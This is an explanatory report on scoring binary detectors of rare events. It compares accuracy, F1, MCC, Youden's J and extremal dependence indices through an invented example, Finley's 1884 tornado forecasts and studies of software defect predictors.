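# Choosing metrics for monitors that must flag rare abnormal inputs

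## How a monitor's errors are counted and scored

A monitor, or detector, labels each input in a stream "alarm" or "no alarm". The inputs might be weather reports, tissue samples, network connections or photographs being sent to another program. Nearly all of them are normal. The people who run the monitor want it to flag the few abnormal ones without raising many false alarms.

To compare two monitors, a team usually runs both on a test set, a collection of inputs already known to be normal or abnormal, and summarizes each monitor's results as a score. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) maps 22 such scores, all computed from the same four counts. The popular scores tend to agree on which monitor is better when normal and abnormal inputs are about equally common. But when abnormal inputs are rare, these scores can rank the two monitors in opposite orders,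 in which case the team's choice of score determines which one it deploys.

### The four counts

By convention an abnormal input is a positive and a normal input is a negative. Every input in the test set then falls under one of four headings:

- true positive (TP): an abnormal input that raised an alarm
- false negative (FN), or miss: an abnormal input that raised no alarm
- false positive (FP), or false alarm: a normal input that raised an alarm
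- true negative (TN): a normal input that raised no alarm

All the scores are illustrated with one invented example. A test set holds 10,000 inputs, 100 of them abnormal, so the prevalence (the share of inputs that are abnormal) is 1%. Detector A catches 50 of the 100 and raises 50 false alarms. Detector C catches 95 and raises 222 false alarms. A silent detector never raises an alarm.

| | TP | FN (misses) | FP (false alarms) | TN |
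|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 9,850 |
| Detector C | 95 | 5 | 222 | 9,678 |
| Silent detector | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 |

The simplest scores are shares of a row or column of this table. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of abnormal inputs that the detector misses, FN / (TP + FN). It is 50% for A and 5% for C. Recall, also called the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of abnormal inputs that the detector catches, TP / (TP + FN), or 1 minus FNR. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm, FP / (FP + TN). It is 0.5% for A and 2.2% for C.

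*A comprehensive survey of error measures for evaluating binary decision making* points out that FNR and FPR each use only two of the four counts. Either one alone is therefore easy to game. A detector that flags nothing has a perfect FPR of zero, and one that flags everything has a perfect FNR.

FPR can also make a large number of false alarms look small. C raises 172 more false alarms than A, but its FPR is only 1.7 percentage points higher because the denominator is 9,900. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) also warns that a large number of false alarms may barely change the rate when there are many normal inputs. Whoever has to answer the alarms will care more about precision, the share of alarms that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). A's precision is 50%, while C's is 30% because only 95 of its 317 alarms are correct.

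### Scores that combine both kinds of error

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the detector labels correctly, (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN). Detector A and the silent detector both get 9,900 of 10,000 right, or 99.0%, because A's 50 false alarms cancel out its 50 catches. A detector beats the silent one on accuracy only if more than half of its alarms are correct. Fewer than half of C's alarms are correct, so it scores 97.7%, below the silent detector. Baygin and colleagues built a near-identical case, also with 100 positives in 10,000, in which a screening model found 80 of the positives but raised 495 false alarms. Its accuracy was 0.949, compared with 0.990 for a rule that never flagged anything.

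F1 leaves the true negatives out. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and in terms of the counts it comes to

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is closer to the smaller of the two than their ordinary average is, so high recall alone can't give a detector a high F1. Detector A has precision 0.50 and recall 0.50, so its F1 is 0.50. Detector C has precision 0.30 and recall 0.95, which average 0.62, but its F1 is 190/417, or 0.456. The silent detector's F1 is 0.

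Balanced accuracy and Youden's J give each class equal weight, however rare it is. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of normal inputs that raise no alarm (the true-negative rate, 1 − FPR). Youden's J is recall minus FPR. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) point out in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* that the two contain the same information, since balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. They illustrate J with three students who take a yes/no exam without studying. One copies a quarter of the answers from the professor's key, one copies half and one copies three quarters, and all of them guess the rest. J equals the share each student copied, whatever the proportion of "yes" answers in the key. In these terms, A is like a student who copied about half the answers (J = 0.495), and C is like one who copied almost all of them (J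 = 0.928).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the true labels and the detector's labels, with each label written as 0 or 1:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1, where every label is wrong, to 1, where every label is right. Labeling by coin toss gives an expected MCC of 0. The formula uses all four counts, and its value stays the same if the names "positive" and "negative" are swapped. F1 ignores true negatives and can change when the names are swapped. Baygin and colleagues held true positives at 90 and false positives and false negatives at 10 each while raising true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stayed at 0.900, and MCC rose from −0.100 to 0.899. (The value MCC approaches as normal inputs increase matters for the software defect predictors below.)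 When they swapped the class names in a different table, F1 rose from 0.727 to 0.984 and MCC stayed at 0.715.

Here are all the scores for the invented example.

| Score | Detector A | Detector C | Silent detector | Better of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.7% | 99.0% | A |
| FPR | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0% | A |
| Precision | 0.500 | 0.300 | undefined | A |
| F1 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0 | A |
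| FNR | 50% | 5% | 100% | C |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.747 | 0.964 | 0.500 | C |
| Youden's J | 0.495 | 0.928 | 0 | C |
| MCC | 0.495 | 0.527 | undefined | C |

C catches 45 more abnormal inputs than A but raises 172 more false alarms, a little under four for each extra catch. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and the formula for each combined score already includes an assumption about that.

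Some of the disagreement is also less certain than the three decimals suggest. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) observe that researchers usually report scores like F1 and MCC without any measure of uncertainty. Their remedy treats each score as a smooth function of the four shares in the table, estimates how much those shares would vary from one test set to the next, and uses that variation to calculate the score's uncertainty. A rough version of that calculation, which treats the errors of A and C as independent, gives a standard error of about 0.045 for the gap between the detectors on both F1 and MCC. The gaps themselves are 0.044 for F1 and 0.032 for MCC, about one standard error or less, so with only 100 abnormal inputs it would be rash to pick a detector on either score. The gap in FNR is clearer, since the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 40% to 60%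 for A and from about 2% to 11% for C.

Even those intervals assume that the inputs are independent. Hong and colleagues studied clustered data, such as repeated measurements of one patient, and in their simulations the naive methods understated the variability. A monitor's inputs are probably clustered too if, for example, a hundred abnormal frames come from the same broken camera.

### What happens when abnormal inputs become rarer

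Test sets rarely have the same prevalence as the stream the monitor will run on. Chicco and colleagues explain that in medicine, physicians supply data on a limited number of sick patients and researchers then add a control group, whose size determines the prevalence. So it helps to know which scores would stay the same if the prevalence changed but the detector did not.

Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, who work on models that predict the properties of chemicals, rebuild the four counts from the prevalence and the two class-wise rates. Write p for the prevalence and T for the number of inputs. Then

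- TP = T·p·TPR
- FN = T·p·(1 − TPR)
- FP = T·(1 − p)·FPR
- TN = T·(1 − p)·(1 − FPR)

Any score calculated from the counts can be rewritten in terms of p, TPR and FPR, and T cancels out. Accuracy becomes p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − FPR), a weighted average of the success rates on abnormal and normal inputs, with weights p and 1 − p. At a prevalence of 1%, normal inputs get 99% of the weight, so accuracy barely reflects how the monitor performs on abnormal ones. At 50%, the weights are equal and accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

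Precision becomes

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

The denominator, q, is the share of all inputs that raise an alarm. For C, the numerator is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 and q is 0.0317, which gives the 30% precision from before. As p approaches zero, so does the first term of q, while the second approaches FPR. Precision therefore falls towards zero for any detector with a nonzero FPR, however good its recall. F1, which equals 2p·TPR / (p + q), also falls towards zero.

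For MCC, dividing TP·TN − FP·FN by T² leaves p(1 − p)·[TPR(1 − FPR) − FPR(1 − TPR)]. The square bracket simplifies to TPR − FPR. The root in the denominator becomes √[q(1 − q)·p(1 − p)], and after cancelling,

MCC = (TPR − FPR)·√[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))].

So MCC is Youden's J times a correction factor, as Chicco and colleagues also derive. The factor is 1 when the detector raises alarms as often as abnormal inputs occur. Detector A raises 100 alarms and there are 100 abnormal inputs, so its MCC and J are both 0.495. Detector C raises alarms on 3.17% of inputs when only 1% are abnormal, so its factor is 0.568, and its J of 0.928 becomes an MCC of 0.527.

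TPR, FPR, FNR, balanced accuracy and J do not depend on the prevalence p. The next table keeps the error rates of A and C fixed and varies only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Accuracy, A / C | Precision, A / C | F1, A / C | MCC, A / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.747 / 0.964 | 0.990 / 0.977 | 0.664 / 0.963 | 0.570 / 0.928 |
| 10% | 0.945 / 0.975 | 0.917 / 0.825 | 0.647 / 0.883 | 0.654 / 0.872 |
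| 1% | 0.990 / 0.977 | 0.500 / 0.300 | 0.500 / 0.456 | 0.495 / 0.527 |
| 0.1% | 0.994 / 0.978 | 0.090 / 0.041 | 0.153 / 0.078 | 0.211 / 0.194 |

At a prevalence of 10%, C scores higher than A on accuracy, F1 and MCC, and by a wide margin on the last two. As prevalence falls, accuracy begins to favour A at about 3.7%, F1 at about 1.4% and MCC at about 0.5%, so A scores higher on all three at 0.1%. In the example at 1%, accuracy and F1 favour A, while MCC still favours C. A team that tested both detectors on a set with 10% abnormal inputs would readily choose C. If only one input in a thousand were abnormal in the real stream, F1 and MCC computed on that stream would both have favoured A.

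People are more likely to overlook dependence on prevalence in MCC than in other scores. In 2020 Chicco and Jurman, in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, introduced it as "unaffected by the unbalanced datasets issue", and the European imaging-informatics recommendations in *ESR Essentials* describe it as a robust metric that addresses class imbalance. These descriptions are right in the sense that a trivial detector can't get a high MCC just because one class is huge. But MCC values don't carry over from one test set to another when prevalence differs, as shown by the formula above and by the 2021 paper, which shares two authors with the 2020 one. In one of the 2021 paper's examples, a classifier with recall and true-negative rate both at 0.7 has an MCC of 0.4 on a balanced dataset, while a classifier with both rates at 0.8 has an MCC of only 0.3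 on a dataset with 5% positives. The second classifier would have the higher MCC if both were tested on either dataset.

Guesné and colleagues show that a model's MCC can fall even when its recall and true-negative rate both rise. Their example is a model with recall 0.68 and true-negative rate 0.85 on a test set where 60% of cases are positive, which gives an MCC of 0.520. They then discard the half of the cases that the model isn't fit to judge. On the remaining cases, recall rises to 0.71 and the true-negative rate to 0.89, but MCC falls to 0.377 because 90% of those cases are positive.

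A detector can also have a low MCC and still do much better than guessing. Chicco and colleagues describe a test that catches 100 of 101 positives and raises 5,000 false alarms among 99,900 negatives. Its MCC is 0.136 and its J is 0.94. An alarm raises the probability that a patient is ill about nineteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.9%. That is poor grounds for treatment, but a patient with no alarm is almost certainly healthy, and the test could work well as a first filter before a better one.

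The choice of metric depends on the question. Chicco and colleagues recommend J for comparing detectors that different groups tested on different data, and Guesné and colleagues propose recomputing MCC as if half the inputs were abnormal. Both suggestions make sense for that purpose, but the balanced MCC seems the wrong tool for deciding whether to run a monitor on a particular stream. C's balanced MCC is 0.928, which is correct for a stream where half the inputs are abnormal but of little use for one where one in a hundred is. It is better to combine the TPR and FPR from the test with the stream's own prevalence in the formulas. This assumes that the two rates stay fixed, and Baygin and colleagues caution that in real data the mix of cases tends to change along with the prevalence. The abnormal inputs in a hand-built test set may well be easier to detect than those in the stream.

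Most detectors compute a number for each input and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, so A and C could be the same detector at two thresholds. Each threshold gives one pair of error rates. Plotting recall against FPR for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a higher number than a randomly chosen normal one. Plotting precision against recall gives a second curve, with area AUPRC. AUPRC depends on prevalence because precision does, while AUROC, like TPR and FPR, does not. When Baygin and colleagues cut the prevalence from 50% to 1% and kept the distributions of the numbers fixed, AUROC stayed at 0.866 while average precision, a standard estimate of AUPRC, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. Both areas summarise performance across all thresholds, but a monitor in operation uses only one.

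### Five scores that go by the name F1

In this report, F1 without a qualifier means alarm-class F1, which treats the abnormal class as the positive class. F1 can also be computed for the normal class, where it measures how precisely and completely the detector identifies normal inputs. There are several ways to combine the two classes into one score. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores. Support-weighted F1 weights each score by the size of its class. Micro-F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over both classes, then applies the F1 formula to the totals.

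| | Detector A | Detector C | Silent detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm-class F1 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.000 |
| Normal-class F1 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.497 |
| Support-weighted F1 | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.985 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.990 | 0.977 | 0.990 |

The last row is accuracy over again, and this is no accident of the example. Suppose each input has exactly one true label and the detector gives it exactly one label. A correctly labelled input is a true positive for its own class, so the true positives of the two classes add up to TP + TN. A wrongly labelled input counts twice. A missed abnormal input, for instance, is a false negative for the abnormal class and a false positive for the normal class. Both sums of errors therefore equal FP + FN, and

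micro-F1 = 2(TP + TN) / [2(TP + TN) + 2(FP + FN)] = accuracy.

*Micro averages in multi-class classification* (2019), a note from the makers of the Weka machine-learning toolkit, applies the same argument to precision and recall separately and finds that both micro-averages equal accuracy for two or more classes.

Support-weighted F1 is arguably more misleading, because it looks like a real F1. In the example, 99% of its weight is on the normal class, and it ranks the silent detector (0.985) above one that catches 95 of 100 abnormal inputs (0.983). Macro-F1 ranks the silent detector last. But half of macro-F1 is the normal-class score, which is close to 1 for almost any detector when abnormal inputs are rare, so a detector with a macro-F1 of 0.75 may have an alarm-class F1 of only 0.50.

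A published "F1" could be any of these, and software defaults don't always give the right one. According to its documentation, the *f1_score* function in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, defaults to the F1 of the class labelled 1. A team that codes its abnormal inputs as 0 and keeps the default will get the normal-class score, which is 0.995 for Detector A. The function also offers micro, macro and weighted F1 as options. Weka prints the class-size-weighted average by default. If a paper on rare events reports an F1 of 0.98 next to an accuracy of 0.98, it is worth checking which F1 it used.

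### When the formula gives 0/0

The table of scores omits precision and MCC for the silent detector because both are undefined. The detector raises no alarms, so TP + FP = 0 and precision is 0 divided by 0. MCC is also 0 divided by 0, because TP + FP is a factor in the product under the root and the numerator is zero too. In general, MCC is undefined whenever a row or column total of the two-by-two table is zero, which happens when the detector gives every input the same label or the test set contains only one kind of input.

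Software usually reports a value for MCC even when the formula's denominator is zero and MCC is undefined. Baygin and colleagues used scikit-learn 1.9.1 to score a rule that never flags anything and got an MCC of 0.000. The R package mlr3measures replaces the zero denominator with 1, which also gives 0, according to its documentation page *classif mcc*.

An MCC of 0 is a sensible choice for the silent detector. As a detector's alarms become rarer, the numerator of MCC shrinks faster than the denominator, so the score tends to 0. It falls slowly, though, and a detector that raised a single, correct alarm in the 10,000 inputs would still have an MCC of 0.10.

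The convention is harder to defend when the test set has no abnormal inputs and the detector correctly raises no alarms. Two of the four totals are then zero, and the formula doesn't approach any particular value. A user reported such a case in scikit-learn's *Add zero_division for single class prediction in MCC* (2024). With only one label present, the function returned 0, but the user expected 1. The maintainers retitled the report as a request for an option that would let users choose the value. Scikit-learn already has such an option for F1, but by default it also returns 0, with a warning, when there are no abnormal inputs and no alarms.

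When abnormal inputs are rare, a batch often contains none. Suppose a team scores its monitor on batches of 100 inputs from a stream in which 1% are abnormal, and averages the results. About 37% of the batches (0.99^100) will contain no abnormal input. On these batches, a flawless monitor's MCC and F1 are undefined and are set to 0 by convention. It scores 1 on the others, so both averages are about 0.63. Adding up the true and false positives and negatives over all the batches and computing each score once gives the correct value, 1.

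## Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 and the trouble with accuracy

In the invented example, Detector A had the same accuracy as the silent detector. In the spring of 1884, John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experimental program of tornado forecasts, and the accuracy he published would have been higher if he had never forecast a tornado. The argument that followed lasted about ten years and produced Youden's J, the square of MCC and a close relative of F1, long before those scores got their present names.

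### The forecasts and the percentage

Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs the dispute from the original papers. Twice a day from March to May, Finley studied the latest weather map and judged whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. A "favorable" forecast counted as correct only if at least one funnel cloud passed clearly inside the district during that period. So each district and period is one input, a tornado makes it a positive, and a "favorable" forecast is an alarm. These are the counts for all three months:

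| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No alarm | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which comes to 96.6% (2,708 of 2,803). He did not print such a table or comment on how good that percentage was.

Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, replied within two months. A forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so he made 44 fewer correct forecasts than that forecaster would have.

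Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints part of Gilbert's reply, which praised the forecasts as encouraging progress and objected only to the scoring. Gilbert wrote that the fallacy was to class forecasts of tornadoes and of no tornadoes together as if they were equally difficult. He added that never forecasting a tornado would have been more accurate than Finley's forecasts in every period Finley had published. The figures in Murphy's history confirm this for each of the three months, but not for every line of Finley's table. The eight-hour forecasts for May included ten alarms, eight of them correct, and were 98.6% accurate, compared with 97.5% for never forecasting a tornado. This fits the rule from the invented example that a detector is more accurate than never raising an alarm only when more than half of its alarms are correct.

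The same forecasts look more mixed on the other scores. Recall is 0.55, FPR 0.026, precision 0.28, F1 0.37, MCC 0.38 and Youden's J 0.52. The forecasts were far from perfect but clearly informative. The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen later suggested comparing the weather that followed each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's alarms and only 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, a ratio of about 33 to 1.

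### What should a forecaster get credit for?

Gilbert thought a tornado forecaster deserved no credit for quiet days, so his first measure divides the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Finley scores 28/123, or 0.228. Meteorologists now call this measure the threat score or the critical success index. If v is Gilbert's ratio, then F1 = 2v/(1 + v), so the two measures always rank detectors in the same order on the same test set.

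Gilbert wasn't satisfied with this ratio, because it also depends on how common the event is. For the "no tornado" forecasts, the ratio is 0.966. His second measure removes the hits expected by luck. A forecaster who issued 100 alarms at random over the 2,803 occasions could expect 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8 hits. Subtracting 1.8 from the ratio's numerator and denominator gives 0.216. The correction is small because random alarms seldom coincide with a rare event.

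The philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce published a different answer in November 1884. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster makes a share i of the forecasts and that someone who guesses makes the rest, calling "tornado" at random with probability r. (The exam students who copied part of the answer key and guessed the rest are the same device.) The two error rates then follow:

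- TPR = i + (1 − i)·r
- FPR = (1 − i)·r

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves i = TPR − FPR. This is the same quantity as Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed for medical tests 66 years later. Finley's i is 0.523 and his r is 0.055. His counts match those expected from a forecaster who knew the answer 52% of the time and otherwise guessed "tornado" about once in 18 tries. On this view, the forecaster gets credit for knowing the answer whether or not a tornado occurs.

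The mathematician Myrick Doolittle argued that a measure of success should be proportional to both precision and recall, so he multiplied them, which gives 0.154 for Finley. He then removed the hits expected by chance from both factors, and the resulting formula is the square of MCC. Finley scores 0.142 on it, which is his MCC of 0.377 squared. Doolittle published the formula in 1885, 90 years before the biochemist Brian Matthews introduced the coefficient now named after him. Squaring loses the sign, so a forecaster who is wrong every time gets a perfect 1 on Doolittle's measure but −1 on MCC.

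Murphy also shows that Doolittle's measure is the product of two differences. The first is Peirce's measure, the alarm rate when there was a tornado minus the alarm rate when there was none (0.523). The second is the comparison Köppen wanted, the tornado rate after an alarm minus the rate after no alarm (0.280 − 0.009 = 0.271). Doolittle therefore gave full credit only if every tornado had an alarm and every alarm was followed by a tornado. He also used the measure to separate skill from chance. He attributed 92% of the 0.154 for the tornado forecasts to skill and 8% to chance. For the "no tornado" forecasts he got 15% skill and 85% chance, which quantifies Gilbert's complaint about quiet days.

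| Author | What earns credit | Finley's score | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | Every correct forecast | 0.966 | Accuracy |
| Gilbert | Hits, as a share of occasions with an alarm or a tornado | 0.228 | Threat score (same ranking as F1) |
| Gilbert | The same, without the lucky hits | 0.216 | Equitable threat score |
| Peirce | The share of forecasts made with full knowledge | 0.523 | Youden's J |
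| Doolittle | Association in both directions, beyond chance | 0.142 | MCC squared |

Doolittle returned to the problem in 1888, describing the task as finding the relation "between the thusness and the soness of the things". He also tried correcting accuracy itself for chance, which lowered Finley's score from 0.966 to 0.355. Meteorologists still use this correction, now called the Heidke skill score. Doolittle himself rejected it. He thought it was a mistake to average the success rates of such different kinds of forecast at all, and that removing the part due to chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

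Later authors reinvented several of these measures, mostly without knowing the originals. Beh (2024) argues in *Looking Into the i of the Storm* that the four men deserve a place in the history of statistics as well as meteorology, because they worked 15 to 20 years before Karl Pearson's main contributions to the analysis of such tables. Doolittle's measure multiplied by the number of forecasts equals Pearson's chi-squared statistic for the same table.

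All of these scores depend on the four counts being accurate, and Finley's were unreliable. He warned that his 800-odd reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported. The scores also depend on how a hit is defined. When George Curtis scored Finley's forecasts for June 1885, Gilbert's first ratio was 0.21, but it rose to 0.40 when Curtis included adjacent districts in both the forecasts and the observations. People often choose between detectors based on smaller differences in such scores.

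### Why scores shrink as events get rarer

In reply to Finley, Gilbert and Peirce proposed scores that give 0 to a forecaster who never predicts a tornado, but another problem remained. *The extreme dependency score* (Stephenson, Casati and colleagues, 2008) showed that as the event being forecast gets rarer, say from ordinary rain to heavy rain to the heaviest rain in years, most standard scores drift towards 0 and accuracy drifts towards 1 for nearly any forecasting system.

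In the earlier prevalence table, Youden's J stayed constant because the detector's error rates were fixed while abnormal inputs became less common. J can fall when events become rarer because their definition is stricter. Stephenson and colleagues compared 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall with rain gauge readings at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. They raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, and raised the forecast amount that triggered an alarm so that alarms stayed exactly as common as events. Recall and J both fell as the events became more extreme.

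Their result assumes that recall falls as a power of prevalence, roughly TPR = κ·p^δ with positive constants κ and δ, and that the ratio of alarms to events, B, settles at a finite value above zero. As prevalence falls, F1 shrinks in proportion to recall because it equals 2·TPR/(1 + B). Youden's J shrinks because both TPR and FPR go to zero. MCC, for any detector better than chance, approaches TPR/√B and so shrinks too. The threat score and Gilbert's and Heidke's corrected scores also shrink.

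The exponent δ measures how quickly a detector's recall falls as prevalence falls. For random alarms, recall equals the share of inputs that raise an alarm, so it falls in proportion to prevalence and δ is 1. A detector whose recall falls more slowly has a δ below 1. For Eskdalemuir, the estimates of δ were 0.21 for the Met Office's forecasts and 0.48 for the crude rule that the next six hours will bring as much rain as the last six. The following table uses δ = 0.21, with κ and B set to 1 for simplicity. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, and so are J and MCC.

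| Prevalence | Accuracy | Recall and F1 | J and MCC | Odds ratio | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.923 | 0.617 | 0.574 | 36 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.988 | 0.380 | 0.374 | 97 | 0.68 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 399 | 0.66 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.145 | 0.144 | 1,975 | 0.66 |

J and MCC fall by three quarters between the first row and the last, although δ is the same throughout. A team that saw only the 0.144 might well conclude that its detector was poor, but most of the drop comes from the rarity of the event.

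The odds ratio, (TP·TN)/(FP·FN), moves the other way and grows without limit for any detector better than chance. It is also easy to misread. Finley's odds ratio of 45 means that the odds of a tornado forecast were 45 times higher when a tornado occurred than when none did. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page of worked scores from an Australian weather research centre, explains it as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit and not a false alarm. That can't be right, since Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms.

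The shrinking scores still reflect real failures. A recall of 0.145 means that the detector misses about 86 events in 100, and whoever relies on it will notice. As Ferro and Stephenson (2011) explain in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, recall and FPR don't depend on prevalence, but they still shrink here because extreme events are harder to forecast well. Comparing scores between events of different rarity is misleading. Two detectors tested on the same events can still be compared, although the differences get harder to see. For rain above 10 mm at Eskdalemuir, accuracy barely separated the Met Office from the crude rule, but the Peirce and Gilbert scores still put the Met Office ahead.

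If recall levels off above zero as events become rarer, so do J, F1 and MCC. In 2008 Stephenson and colleagues knew of no weather forecasting system for which this had happened. But the weather events in their analysis become rarer by becoming more extreme. If a monitor is built to detect one fixed kind of fault, there is no obvious reason for its performance to get worse just because the fault occurs less often. If its performance doesn't get worse, the earlier prevalence formulas apply and J stays the same.

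### The extremal dependence index

One remedy is to score how fast recall falls as events become rarer, rather than recall itself. Stephenson and colleagues did this with the extreme dependency score, (ln p − ln TPR) / (ln p + ln TPR). The score settled near 0.65 for the Met Office and 0.35 for the crude rule, and it is 0 for random alarms. But the formula leaves out false alarms, so a forecaster who always says "rain" gets a perfect 1. The score also depends on prevalence. In an example from Ferro and Stephenson, a system with a recall of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.05 scores 0.59 when events make up 10% of occasions and 0.34 when they make up 30%.

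Ferro and Stephenson replaced p with the false-positive rate. When a detector raises as many alarms as there are events, its FPR shrinks in step with prevalence, so the new score has the same limit as the old one. They called it the extremal dependence index:

EDI = (ln FPR − ln TPR) / (ln FPR + ln TPR).

EDI is easier to interpret if TPR is written as a power of FPR. If TPR = FPR^γ, then EDI = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). Random alarms have equal TPR and FPR, so γ is 1 and EDI is 0. A detector with a high TPR at a tiny FPR has a γ near 0 and an EDI near 1. For Finley, ln FPR is −3.643 and ln TPR is −0.600, so γ is 0.165 and EDI is 0.72. With 51 tornado occasions, the standard error is about 0.05 if the errors were independent.

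Comparing Finley's EDI of 0.72 with the Met Office's 0.65 means little, because Ferro and Stephenson advise computing EDI only after recalibration, which means moving the alarm threshold until there are as many alarms as events. Finley raised 100 alarms for 51 events, but his forecasts were only yes-or-no, so there is no threshold to move. Withdrawing 49 alarms at random would have lowered his EDI to about 0.54, while withdrawing 49 false alarms would have raised it to 0.78. The recalibrated value probably lies between the two, a range wide enough to cover most of the difference between a good system and a mediocre one.

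The index also equals 1 whenever there are no misses, almost regardless of the false alarms. Had Finley forecast a tornado on every occasion except one quiet one, he would have had 51 hits, 2,751 false alarms and a perfect EDI, with a J of 0.0004. A symmetric version, SEDI, adds the logarithms of 1 − FPR and 1 − TPR:

SEDI = [ln FPR − ln TPR − ln(1 − FPR) + ln(1 − TPR)] / [ln FPR + ln TPR + ln(1 − FPR) + ln(1 − TPR)].

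Finley's SEDI is 0.75. SEDI is undefined when any of the four counts is zero, which is awkward for rare events because a small test set may well contain no misses. In the limit, both indices are also independent of the constant κ. If two detectors had equal exponents, their indices would converge to the same number, even if one detector could catch three times as many events as the other at every level of rarity.

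Meteorologists have still found the indices useful. Hitchens and Brooks (2014), in *Evaluation of SPC Outlooks using the Symmetric Extremal Dependency Index*, applied SEDI to the US Storm Prediction Center's severe-storm outlooks, which are modern successors to Finley's forecasts. Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, tested EDI on wind forecasts at the Croatian weather service. They were surprised to find that it gave consistent assessments of forecast quality for both frequent and rare events, though it had some of the known limitations of such measures.

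For someone who has to answer the alarms, EDI's largest gap is that it does not measure precision. It depends only on the two error rates, so Detector C from the invented example scores 0.97 at any prevalence, even as its precision falls from 30% to 4%.

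## Software defect predictors: when F1 and MCC pick different winners

F1 and MCC both depend on precision, unlike the extremal dependence index, but they can still rank detectors differently. The largest comparison of the two comes from software engineering. A defect predictor labels each module of a program (a file, a class or a single routine) as likely or unlikely to contain a bug, so that testers know where to look first. A defective module is a positive, and flagging a module is an alarm.

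*On the Use of Evaluation Measures for Defect Prediction Studies* looked at 111 studies from 2010 to 2020 and found that over half used either a single measure or a set of measures prone to bias on imbalanced data. F1 is among the most popular measures. Yao and Shepperd (2021), in *The impact of using biased performance metrics on software defect prediction research*, estimated from a search and a sample of 291 papers that about 800 papers had used F1 in the previous five years.

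### How often the winner changes

Most of those papers don't print the four counts, so nobody can simply recompute the scores to see whether MCC would have changed their conclusions. Yao and Shepperd looked for studies that had reported both F1 and MCC for the same predictors on the same data, rather than trying to rebuild the counts. They then paired the predictors within each data set, so three predictors tested on two data sets give six pairs. A pair is a reversal if one predictor has the higher F1 and the other has the higher MCC.

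*Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (Yao and Shepperd, 2020) found eight usable studies with 4,017 pairs to compare, and F1 and MCC picked different winners in 927 of them (23%). The 2021 paper extended the search to 38 studies and 12,471 pairs, and the winner changed in 2,737 (21.95%). For comparison, two unrelated scores would disagree about half the time.

The figure is less precise than the paper's 95% interval of 0.219 to 0.220 suggests. The usual formula for a proportion gives about 0.212 to 0.227, and even that assumes the pairs are independent. They aren't, because a predictor that a study compares with ten others appears in ten pairs. Four of the 38 studies also supply just over half of all the pairs.

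Reversals are much more common when the two predictors have similar F1 scores:

| Gap in F1 | Pairs | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third (below 0.031) | 4,080 | 1,364 | 33% |
| Middle third | 4,438 | 943 | 21% |
| Largest third | 3,953 | 430 | 11% |

Yao and Shepperd mistakenly write that a result in the smallest third is "as likely as not" to point in the wrong direction. Their figure of 0.502 is the odds of a reversal (1,364 reversals to 2,716 agreements), so the probability is one in three.

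Many of these reversals are probably between predictors whose differences on either score are too small to establish from the data. In the 2020 collection, the median data set had 400 modules and the median share of defective modules was about 13.5%, so a typical data set probably had roughly 50 defective modules. Even with 100 positives, the gap between Detectors A and C had a standard error of about 0.045. Yao and Shepperd reply that most of the studies used significance tests, and that a simulated test could detect F1 differences below 0.01. But the simulation seems to treat each of a data set's 911 modules as a separate measurement of F1, although each run on the whole data set produces only one F1 value.

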